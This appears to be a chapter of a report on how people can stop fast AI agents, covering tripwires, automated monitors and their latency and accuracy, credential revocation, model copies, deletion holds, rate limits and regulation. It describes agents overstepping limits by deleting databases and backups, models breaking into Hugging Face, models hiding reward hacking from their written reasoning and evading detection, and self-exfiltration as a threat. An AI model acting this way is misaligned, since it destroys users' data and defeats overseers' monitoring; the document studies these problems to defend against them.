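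Researchers have built tripwires that act on their own. *Tripwire* (2026) describes robots controlled by an AI agent that writes its own stopping rules as short programs. While the robot moves, the program repeatedly checks camera images, distances and its own record of earlier checks. It returns either "false" or a reason to stop, such as a person 0.6 metres away and approaching at 0.3 metres a second. If it returns a reason, the robot's current action is interrupted and the agent receives the reason and plans again. To avoid stopping repeatedly for the same bystander, the agent can write the next rule to stop the robot only if that person comes closer.

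No human has to decide anything during this process, so the robot can react in time to someone who steps in front of it. But the agent chooses the trigger and controls the reset. This is a reasonable way to protect bystanders from a cooperative robot, but it is useless against an agent that resists being stopped. Under the Singapore guidance, developers should build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

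The clearest, though narrower, example in a widely used product is the set of classifiers that Anthropic placed in front of Claude Fable 5 when it released the model in June 2026. They sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The classifiers act on each request without waiting for a person, and if they trip by mistake, the user still gets an answer, only a less capable one. They do not stop the model, and they classify requests by topic instead of comparing a number with a limit, so they are closer to automated monitors than to a circuit breaker.

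## Using automated monitors to detect and stop an AI system

An *automated monitor* is software, often itself an AI model, that evaluates another system's actions and can flag or block them. A tripwire compares a measurement with a limit, whereas a monitor can also consider context. In the invented case, a monitor could have compared the agent's commands with its instruction to clear old files and detected that the commands deleted live customer records. It might have stopped the agent at the first wrong deletion without blocking legitimate bulk deletions, which the 100-record rule would block.

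The argument that people are too slow to stop a fast AI system is much weaker when the supervisor is also a machine. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Speed is probably the easier requirement to meet, but the monitor also has to be accurate, and something has to act on its findings before the harm becomes permanent.

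### From an action to a verdict

Monitoring an action takes four steps:

1. Software records what the agent is about to do or has just done, such as sending a command to a database.
2. It adds context, which may include the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.
3. The monitor examines all this and returns a verdict.
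4. Other software carries out the response. It may let the action run, block it, pause the agent, put a question to the user or alert staff.

An *inline* monitor goes through these steps before the action happens, while the agent waits. An *asynchronous* monitor reviews the action afterwards, while the agent keeps working. Inline monitoring can prevent a disaster that takes only one command, but it also delays every harmless action. Asynchronous monitoring doesn't slow the agent down, so the monitor can be a larger model or can study a whole session at once, but the first harmful action always goes through.

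Only an inline monitor could have blocked the single call that wiped PocketOS's database, but an asynchronous one might have caught the agent searching for another credential a few steps earlier.

### The cost of checking every step

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) measured how much an inline check slows an agent down. Their monitor, Safety Sentry, is a small language model that classifies each proposed action as one to execute, ask the user about, or refuse. They timed it on 277 steps from 50 tasks, alongside Llama Guard 3, a simpler classifier that only labels an action safe or unsafe. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

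| | Time per step | Compared with the agent | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 3.75 seconds | – | – |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 seconds | 42% | 78 tokens (word fragments) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 seconds | 4% | 3 tokens |

With Safety Sentry inline, each step takes 5.32 seconds, so an hour of work becomes 85 minutes. The delay is noticeable, but far shorter than if a person had to approve every step. The simpler classifier would add less than three minutes, but it gives no reason for its verdict, so a person who receives its alert has to examine the whole situation from the beginning. Safety Sentry uses its extra second and a half per step to produce an explanation and, where necessary, a question for the user.

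A company can combine the two types by running a fast classifier on every step and a slower monitor only on the steps the classifier flags. If the classifier took 0.15 seconds and flagged one step in ten, and the slower monitor took 1.57 seconds, the average delay would be about 0.31 seconds, or 8% of the agent's own time. But the slower monitor never examines harmful steps that the classifier misses. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful steps and the slower monitor recognises 93% of those, the combination catches only 88%.

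### How much a late review lets through

The same timings show how far an agent can get before an asynchronous monitor stops it. If a review arrives 30 minutes after the action it concerns, an agent that takes a step every 3.75 seconds will have taken another 480 steps.

| Delay from action to stop | Further steps at 3.75 seconds each |
|---|---|
| 1.57 seconds | 0 |
| 1 minute | 16 |
| 17 minutes (the invented company's response) | 272 |
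| 30 minutes | 480 |
| 2.5 hours | 2,400 |

An asynchronous monitor that starts at once and finishes within 3.75 seconds is therefore nearly as good as an inline one against harm that takes several steps, provided the system can be stopped just as quickly. A monitor that reviews logs once a week is also asynchronous, so a company that knows only that its supplier uses "asynchronous monitoring" can't tell how quickly the monitor would detect harm.

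The monitor also has to keep up with the agent. If each verdict takes five seconds and the agent takes a step every 3.75 seconds, a single monitor falls 1.25 seconds further behind with each step and is 20 minutes behind after an hour. Running several monitors in parallel solves this if each can judge its step without waiting for the others' verdicts.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to the harm, since an agent might use all 480 steps to read documents or delete thousands of files in a single step.

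### How often the monitor is right

To train and test Safety Sentry, Chen and colleagues assembled 9,203 agent steps. Some came from existing safety tests. The rest came from agents working in real business software, including a chat service, a health-records system and a password manager, all filled with invented data. Two language models labelled every step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked all the labels in the test set. They kept 1,436 steps for testing, along with a separate set from an email service that was absent from the training data.

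| Result | Main test | New email service |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Steps it refused, out of those it should have refused | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Needless questions, out of steps it should have let through | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Steps it let through, out of those it should have asked about | 5.0% | 7.7% |

The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, got 72.7% right on the main test and 80.8% on the email service. Safety Sentry's lead on the main test probably overstates its advantage, because it had learned from thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test and the general models had not. Its lead of about 4.5 points on the email service is a better guide to how it would do in unfamiliar software. Even so, a small specialised monitor did at least as well as a much larger model, which matters when the monitor has to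 check every step.

Safety Sentry refuses 92.7% of the steps that deserve refusal, so about one in 14 gets a different verdict. It asks the user about some of those, and the user may still catch them, but the rest run. Companies are unlikely to accept that as the only protection for an irreplaceable backup, and Chen and colleagues intend Safety Sentry as one layer among several.

The needless questions are also a problem. An agent working for eight hours at 5.32 seconds a step takes about 5,400 steps. If all were harmless and 5.1% led to a question, the user would receive around 270 questions a day, or one every 107 seconds. At the rate for the email service, the user would receive nearly 900. Ordinary work is probably easier to judge than the test, in which more than 60% of the steps deserved a question or a refusal, so the true number should be lower. But approval fatigue would set in at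 far fewer than 270 questions a day.

Operators can adjust this balance without retraining the monitor. Safety Sentry assigns a probability to each of its three verdicts. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

and lets the action run only if *q* reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen. With probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, *q* is 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 would let the action run, and one of 0.7 would send a question to the user. The threshold that gave the lowest combined rate of needless and missing questions was 0.78 for the password manager but only 0.38 for a system that handles support tickets.

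The right verdict can also depend on the user. One person may want to confirm every change to a customer's record, while another has approved such changes in advance. In pairs of cases that differed only in a note about the user's preferences, Safety Sentry was right 88.4% of the time without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Even a fast monitor will get many such cases wrong if it judges only the action.

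### What OpenAI and Google run

By late 2026, large developers were monitoring agents used by both their own staff and their customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added monitoring to all external use involving tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as a "significant compute cost". The monitor examines the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by making destructive changes the user did not request.

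According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this monitor runs asynchronously. If it detects something potentially severe, it can pause or end the conversation without waiting for a person. A separate system, part of which works inline, looks for people misusing the model for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In higher-risk settings, classifiers monitor activity inside the model as it writes. If they find signs of harmful content, the answer pauses on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

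In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe Google's plan, in which delayed review is enough for low-risk, reversible actions, but particularly dangerous actions must be blocked before they happen. Google had by then used a prototype to review a million tasks by coding agents, and had drawn on the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent.

| What the monitor covers | Timing | Response |
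|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff's use of Astra with tools | Not specified | Pages people who can stop the work |
| OpenAI customers' use of Astra with tools | Asynchronous | Can pause or end the conversation automatically |
| Dangerous requests to Astra | Partly inline | Blocks the answer |
| Google's coding agents (prototype) | Asynchronous | Sends findings to people for review |
| Google's Gemini Spark agent | Live | Allows a response in real time, for example to unintended deletion |

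Most of the events that Google's prototype flagged came from agents that, like the invented one, had misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it. That is encouraging for this kind of monitoring, because an agent that has simply made a mistake has no reason to hide it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes. Coverage also varies between products, and in some the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the agent. Shah and Flynn name three measures that together take such weaknesses into account: *coverage*, the share of activity the monitor examines; *recall*, the share of misbehaviour it catches; and *time to response*.

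If a monitor's coverage, recall, and rate of timely stops are independent, multiplying them gives the share of harm it prevents. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of an agent's activity, catches 93% of the harmful actions it examines, and leads to a stop in time in 80% of those cases. It then prevents 71% of the harm. Perfect recall would raise this only to 76%, while always stopping the agent in time would raise it to 88%. A developer that publishes only its monitor's accuracy leaves out the rate of timely stops, which matters most in this example.

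### Errors in common

A second monitor adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. A monitor can also share weaknesses with the agent it supervises. Both may be versions of one model or have learned from similar data, so an instruction that misleads the agent can mislead the monitor too. For example, if an agent took "old files" to include the records of inactive customers, a monitor built on the same model might well make the same mistake. Giving the monitor different information can help as much as using a different model. A monitor that could check when each customer last placed an order would not have to rely on the agent's reading of the instruction.

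OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in its protections against biological misuse by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers that check it. This makes shared errors less likely, but measuring the remaining overlap requires testing both on the same difficult cases.

Some harm is also hard to recognise in any single action. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money over the month. A monitor that judged one sale at a time might have approved every discount. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and the results improved substantially.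 But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

A monitor that reviews a longer stretch of work is more likely to detect such a pattern, but it must wait for the pattern to develop. A pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) lists several dangers that develop slowly, including hidden weaknesses that a model inserts into code and poisoned training data for later models. The harm window for these dangers may last for months, and the main difficulty is detecting them at all rather than detecting them quickly.

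### When the reasoning stops being informative

Written reasoning is especially useful to a monitor because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Training can accidentally cause the agent to stop writing down its plans, and the monitor then loses its earliest warning.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google. A penalty meant to discourage a model from *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was also affecting what the model wrote in its reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the results do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

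| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's words would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them.

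If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The model would have left 112 of them out of its reasoning at the start and 459 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown a 10% drop in hacks when the actual number had risen by 26%. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

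OpenAI has found a related trend without such an accident. Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehaviour may have become harder to detect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers better evidence that its behaviour improved. In tests with bait, Sol tried to access forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Those tests counted the models' actions, so the results depend less on what the models wrote. But a model may behave better when it recognises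 a test, as OpenAI also notes.

When monitors can't rely on an agent's reasoning, they can still check its actions, since the agent must act to do harm. Shah and Flynn expect that Google will have to rely more on behaviour as models learn to hide their reasoning, and may need to inspect models' inner workings. Checking actions often leaves less time to intervene, because an action can reveal a plan only once the agent has begun to carry it out.

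### The person after the alert

Even when a monitor reaches a verdict in 1.57 seconds, the whole response is slow if the verdict then has to wait for a person. What matters most is whether the agent keeps running during the wait. If the software pauses the agent before asking a person, an hour's deliberation delays the work by an hour. An agent that is allowed to continue after the alert can take 960 more steps in that hour, at the pace Chen and colleagues measured.

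OpenAI's monitor for customers can pause an agent before a person reviews its actions. In ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, the user may then review what the agent did and decide whether to resume, and monitoring continues if they do. This limits the harm window to the time the pause takes to work, but the person deciding whether to resume usually wants the task finished. Because of privacy commitments, the user does not always get a detailed explanation. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks, so many users will probably come to see a pause as a false alarm.

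OpenAI describes a system for its staff's use of Astra that pages people who can stop the work. Unless something pauses the agent in the meantime, the response time again includes the time those people take to answer the page, understand the situation and decide what to do.

People can also receive a warning and fail to understand its importance. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team saw signs of misbehaviour in late May, the company opened a security incident on 5 July, and it began stopping the runs on 19 July after another alert. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the earlier signs were. A faster monitor would not have shortened that seven-week delay unless it could also have stopped the runs or shown the right people why they should stop them.

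Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in. The models were running with reduced safeguards because the company wanted to measure what they could do.

Regulators are further from the events than a developer's staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to intervene in an agent's actions. A regulator can require a company to have a monitor and a working way to stop the system, but it cannot realistically use either during an incident.

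### Stopping the agent

Even a correct and immediate decision to stop an agent takes time to carry out. A company has to halt the agent's computation, withdraw its access, and deal with any work it has already handed to other software.

Halting the computation is usually the quickest part of stopping an AI system. An operating system can end an ordinary program within a second or so. If the agent depends on a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off further instructions by refusing the agent's next request. But a cloud provider may still complete a deletion request it accepted before the agent stopped, and scheduled jobs and helper agents may keep running.

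How fast a company can withdraw access depends on how each service checks credentials. Some services look up the credential every time the agent uses it, so revocation works from the next request. Others accept a token until the expiry time written into it, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. Revocation then only prevents the agent from renewing the token. After revocation, a token valid for an hour could allow up to 960 more steps at 3.75 seconds each, and one valid for five minutes up to 80.

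An engineer should normally halt the agent first, then immediately revoke its credentials so that nothing else can use them. If the agent runs on a machine the company does not control, revocation may be the only option, and the shortest possible response time is then the lifetime of the agent's tokens.

In the invented case, suppose that recording an action took one second, an asynchronous monitor needed 1.57 seconds and halting the program took another second. The agent would have stopped less than four seconds after the first wrong deletion, more than eight minutes before it reached the backup. If the only way to stop it had been the two-minute revocation, the response would have taken about 2 minutes and 3 seconds, and a faster monitor would barely have shortened it.

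These figures are assumed, and a company has to measure its own. Google tracks time to response, but Shah and Flynn give no numbers for it. A drill should measure the time until the agent's last action, because a stop command can return success while something is still running.

An agent may also react to being blocked. OpenAI's coding tools include an automated reviewer that can reject a command, and the company tested what its models did after a rejection. A model passed if it gave up or looked for a safer way to do the job, and failed if it retried a similar command or tried to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Blocking one action at a time gives a less cooperative agent more chances to evade the monitor, so a monitor that detects deliberate evasion should pause the agent altogether.

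### Copies on other machines

A switch stops only the machines it is connected to. A trained model is a set of files that can run on any computer with enough suitable hardware, so halting one copy does not stop another that is running elsewhere.

Whether a developer can stop every copy of a model depends on who holds the model's files. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can centrally cut off every agent that uses it, even if the agents' own programs run on thousands of customers' machines. The developer of an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download, can shut down its own copy but cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

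A model that copied its own files out of the developer's control would put the developer in the same position. Anthropic's pilot risk report lists a model doing this and then operating on its own as one of the pathways to catastrophic harm. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved versions of the model, and restricts who can access them.

When a system has many copies, the method for stopping them has to be almost perfectly reliable. If each of 100 copies has an independent 99% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stop is only 37%. Any copies left running may then multiply again. In the earlier example, where copies doubled every 15.4 hours, a system that lost 999 of every 1,000 copies would return to its previous size in about six and a half days.

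Like the switch, the monitor can't cover a copy running on somebody else's hardware, because it can examine only what the company's own software records. The best time to intervene is while the system's files are still being transferred out. One terabyte of files would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about 13 minutes over one ten times as fast. An automated monitor could detect and cut off the transfer in either case, but a person who needed 17 minutes to respond would be in time only on the slower connection.

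## Slowing actions and keeping them reversible

On the slower connection, the developer would keep its files because the theft would take longer, even though nobody responded any faster. Tripwires and automated monitors shorten the response time. The third answer to the argument from speed is to lengthen the harm window, either by making a system take longer to do damage or by letting people undo the damage afterwards. This gives people more time even if they haven't noticed anything yet. For example, a company that delays all deletions will delay the harmful ones without having to recognise them.

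### Limits on how much a system can do

A *rate limit* caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. Further actions have to wait, but the system keeps running. The coding agent that wiped 48,000 files took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. At a limit of ten deletions a minute, it would have needed 80 hours.

The most a company can lose before it intervenes is its rate limit multiplied by its response time. If the company in the invented case could tolerate losing 300 records and always responded in 17 minutes, it could allow about 17 deletions a minute. If its slowest responses took two and a half hours, it could allow only two a minute. At that rate, a legitimate job of clearing 48,000 old files would take nearly 17 days, so strict limits are better suited to actions a system seldom performs in bulk, such as paying new recipients.

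Rate limits don't help against a single destructive action, such as the call that wiped PocketOS's database. A limit on the number of commands also protects very little, because one command can delete a whole folder. If a hundred copies of an agent may each delete ten records a minute, together they may delete 1,000. The company can prevent this by setting one limit on the database, shared by everything that uses it.

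### A 24-hour hold on deletion

With a waiting period, software accepts a request at once but completes it only after a fixed delay, and people can cancel it before then. This works even against a single destructive command.

Suppose the invented company had put a 24-hour hold on all deletions, including deletions of backups, and the agent went wrong at 2:00 on a Tuesday. The company could have recovered the first customer records until 2:00 on Wednesday and the backup until 2:09. The harm window would have been 24 hours and nine minutes instead of nine minutes, and nobody would have had to wake up. An engineer who found the alert at 9:00 on Tuesday and took the same 16 minutes as before to diagnose the problem, get permission and revoke the agent's access would have finished at 9:16, with almost 17 hours left to cancel the deletions.

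Even with the hold, customers might have had no service until the engineer restored their records, because software often hides deleted data immediately and erases it later.

A 24-hour hold is also too short for weekends. The table assumes that staff work from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday.

| Agent deletes data | Staff return | 24-hour hold | 48-hour hold | 72-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
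| Tuesday 2:00 | Tuesday 9:00 | In time | In time | In time |
| Friday 18:00 | Monday 9:00 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Saturday 12:00 | Monday 9:00 | Too late | In time, by three hours | In time |

If the Monday were a public holiday, even the 72-hour hold in the Friday case would run out before staff returned to work. Counting the hold in working days avoids the problem.

PocketOS lost its database because its cloud host, Railway, delayed only some deletions. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when customers made them on its dashboard, the web page where they manage their data. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, and Railway (2026) acknowledges that deletions there were immediate, "with no recovery path". PocketOS's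 founder contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a 24-hour hold would have been long enough.

The gap was already known. After another customer lost a storage volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Within about a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API. It also recovered PocketOS's data, as Tom's Hardware reported, although for more than a day it couldn't say whether recovery was possible.

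Railway now delays deletions by default, according to a simplified version of the code published by Abdelwahab, who works there. An agent that sends an ordinary deletion command therefore gets the delay without requesting it. If another command can skip the delay, the agent's credentials should not allow it to use that command.

### Backups and rollback

A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. If nobody notices the damage, the harm window depends on how long the company keeps its backups. If it keeps one a day for 30 days and an agent starts quietly corrupting customers' addresses, people have about 30 days to find out before the last clean copy expires. Restoring a backup also erases any work done since it was made, so the later people discover the damage, the more work they lose.

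Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its database, and its newest copy elsewhere was three months old. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says the show can't air, which suggests nobody had a usable copy.

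In their article on the EU's AI Act, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rollbacks and kill switches may both fail for autonomous agents. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an agent has taken irreversible actions. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody specified those events in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations.

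The argument about rollbacks is convincing for actions that affect other people. If a purchasing agent orders 500 pumps by mistake, restoring the company's database erases its record of the order without cancelling the order. The argument is weaker within a company's own systems, because whether an action can be undone there often depends on the surrounding software. A deletion command that was permanent on Railway in April was reversible in May.

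The argument about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can stop an agent on a vague suspicion without having foreseen the problem, but needs enough time to become suspicious, which holds and rate limits can provide.

### Small releases and permissions that lapse

Software companies often release a change to a few customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This practice has become more important as AI writes more code. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which unreviewed changes rose by 31.3%. In a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-written code better than human code at review, but 78% reported more incidents traceable to it. As paddo points out, neither data set links a particular reviewed change to a later failure, so the cause remains uncertain.

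Suppose a change damages the records of one customer in 1,000, and the company has 100,000 customers. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 100 of them, while releasing it to 1% would harm about one. But the smaller release has a 37% chance of harming nobody, in which case the company would see no problem and release the change to everyone. Starting with 5% of customers reduces the chance of missing the fault to 0.7%, but harms about five customers. The company can use the same method with a new agent by giving it access to a few customers' records first.

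Small releases cannot catch damage that appears only after the first stage ends. They also fail if the first customers share a database with everyone else, because one bad command can then affect every customer. An agent that behaves well only while its access is limited would also pass the first stage.

Most permissions last until somebody withdraws them, but if a permission expires automatically, the system loses access even when people do nothing. The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers.

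Permissions that expire limit how long a system can act unnoticed. If OpenAI's staff had needed to renew its models' access every day in July, the models could not have used that access for a week without anyone looking at them, though they could still have used credentials stolen from others. Expiry doesn't help with damage done in nine seconds. Renewals can also cause approval fatigue. Fifty agents with hourly permissions need 400 renewals in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, while daily permissions need only 50.

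### Why rollback cannot recover a leak

A company can undo a deletion if one copy of the data survives. To undo a leak, it would have to destroy every copy outside its control, and it can't know whether it has succeeded. Sandberg groups releasing information with using non-renewable resources, as acts that take away later choices.

A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't change its customers' medical histories. For information like that, the delay has to come before the information leaves. Limiting outgoing data to one gigabyte an hour would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model to nearly six weeks, but it wouldn't noticeably delay a stolen password, which is only a few bytes long. Holding all outgoing messages for a day would delay the password, but few companies could work with their email arriving that late.

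Postponing a leak can be as good as preventing it, because most secrets eventually stop mattering. Sandberg adds that secrets have half-lives, since people leak them and spies steal them. If half of all secrets of a certain kind come out within eight years, about 71% will last the four years their owners need. An owner who needs a secret to stay safe for much longer is at risk even if no AI system is involved.

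### Why competitors remove delays

The main objection to all these methods is that delay loses money or advantage, so whoever removes the delay gets ahead. Sandberg describes "fastest takes all" competitions, in which being faster matters more than being good.

Sandberg's best example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Trading delays fell from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. He cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Automation has benefited everyone in some ways, by making shares easier to trade and prices more informative. Other benefits are zero-sum, because a trader who is a millisecond faster than a rival with the same information gets a better place in the queue and the rival gets a worse one.

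Sandberg also cites a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams race to build the first transformative AI. If safety work slows teams down in this model, they tend to build unsafe AI, and the danger grows when they can see one another's progress.

An example shows why each side removes a waiting period that both would prefer to keep. Suppose two companies compete for $10 million of sales. They split the sales equally if they are equally fast, but if only one drops its waiting period, that company gets $8 million. Dropping the waiting period also adds $2 million to a company's expected losses from accidents. The table gives the first company's sales minus these added losses.

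| | Rival keeps the delay | Rival drops the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the delay | $5 million | $2 million |
| Company drops the delay | $6 million | $3 million |

Each company does better by dropping the delay, whatever the other does. When both drop it, each makes $3 million instead of $5 million.

Armed forces are under similar pressure. Early in 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Elon Musk's rule for handling requirements, "delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes the speech and warns that states in a race for first-mover advantage will neglect safety. The speech is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants but doesn't show which safeguards, if any, the Pentagon has removed. Sandberg describes a more specific pressure on drone pilots. As the rest of the system gets faster,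 the pilot becomes its slowest part, yet acting responsibly takes time. Pilots can expect blame for poor performance if they are slow and for any morally questionable decision if they hurry.

Competition doesn't remove every delay, however. Railway has competitors, and it still added a 48-hour hold. Customers who delete data don't have to wait, and the host pays only for two more days of storage. Competition is most likely to remove delays that slow down the work customers pay for or that an enemy can exploit.

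Some delays are also dangerous. Sandberg uses the term "state risk" for a danger that continues as long as a situation lasts. If a company holds every security update for 24 hours, known flaws stay open for another day, and an attacker may exploit them in that time.

### Speed limits for everyone

A rule that applies to all competitors can remove the disadvantage of being slow. In the example of the two companies, a fine of more than $1 million for dropping the delay would make it better for each company to keep the delay, whatever its rival did. Sandberg thinks governments are unlikely to control the growth of technology in general but can certainly impose speed limits in particular areas, such as delays on stock markets.

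The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre, known as a speed bump. The delay is too short for a human trader to use, but it lets the exchange update the prices of certain orders before a faster trader can exploit the old ones, which reduces the reward for being slightly faster. An exchange can also collect orders and match them all in an auction that ends at a random moment. If that moment can fall anywhere within a second, a one-millisecond lead makes a difference only one time in 1,000.

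Speed bumps therefore show how a rule can make a small lead less valuable, but they are weak evidence that rules could give people time to supervise AI. The delays are far too short for that, and an exchange can enforce them because every order passes through its own computers. Nobody has similar control over rival AI developers, let alone rival armies. An army could remove a waiting period from its software without outsiders finding out. Worldwide rules also look unlikely at present. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents' opposing positions in November.

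### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to have a means of stopping them, but it doesn't say how much time people must have to use it. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisors must be able to:

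- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article also in effect delays action based on systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override. Rate limits and holds would qualify.

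None of this binds companies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the obligations will not cover many agents, because the high-risk category is limited to certain regulated products and their safety components, and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. An agent that clears old files would probably not qualify.

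Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the companies that build high-risk systems and the deployers that use them. Builders must design for oversight and specify what deployers should do. Deployers must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk arises, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige them to carry out more complex oversight measures. The article also assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that its actions can technically be halted or reversed. A company might satisfy the article's wording with a stop button that nobody could reach within nine seconds.

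### What the United States and China have said

The US and Chinese governments have said more about human control than about how to ensure it. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

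Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first part of the statement covers every military decision, whereas the second would allow a person to approve an operation and leave the choice of individual targets to software.

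China's account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the article does not mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

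Bessent's wording sets no minimum time for the person involved to decide, so an officer with a few seconds per target would satisfy it. A minimum review time would be a stronger commitment, but harder to keep against an enemy that might be cheating. The incident channel may be more useful in the short term, because a government whose system has malfunctioned could use it to tell the other side that the malfunction was not an attack. The call would take minutes, so it can prevent retaliation only if the other side's systems wait at least that long before they respond.
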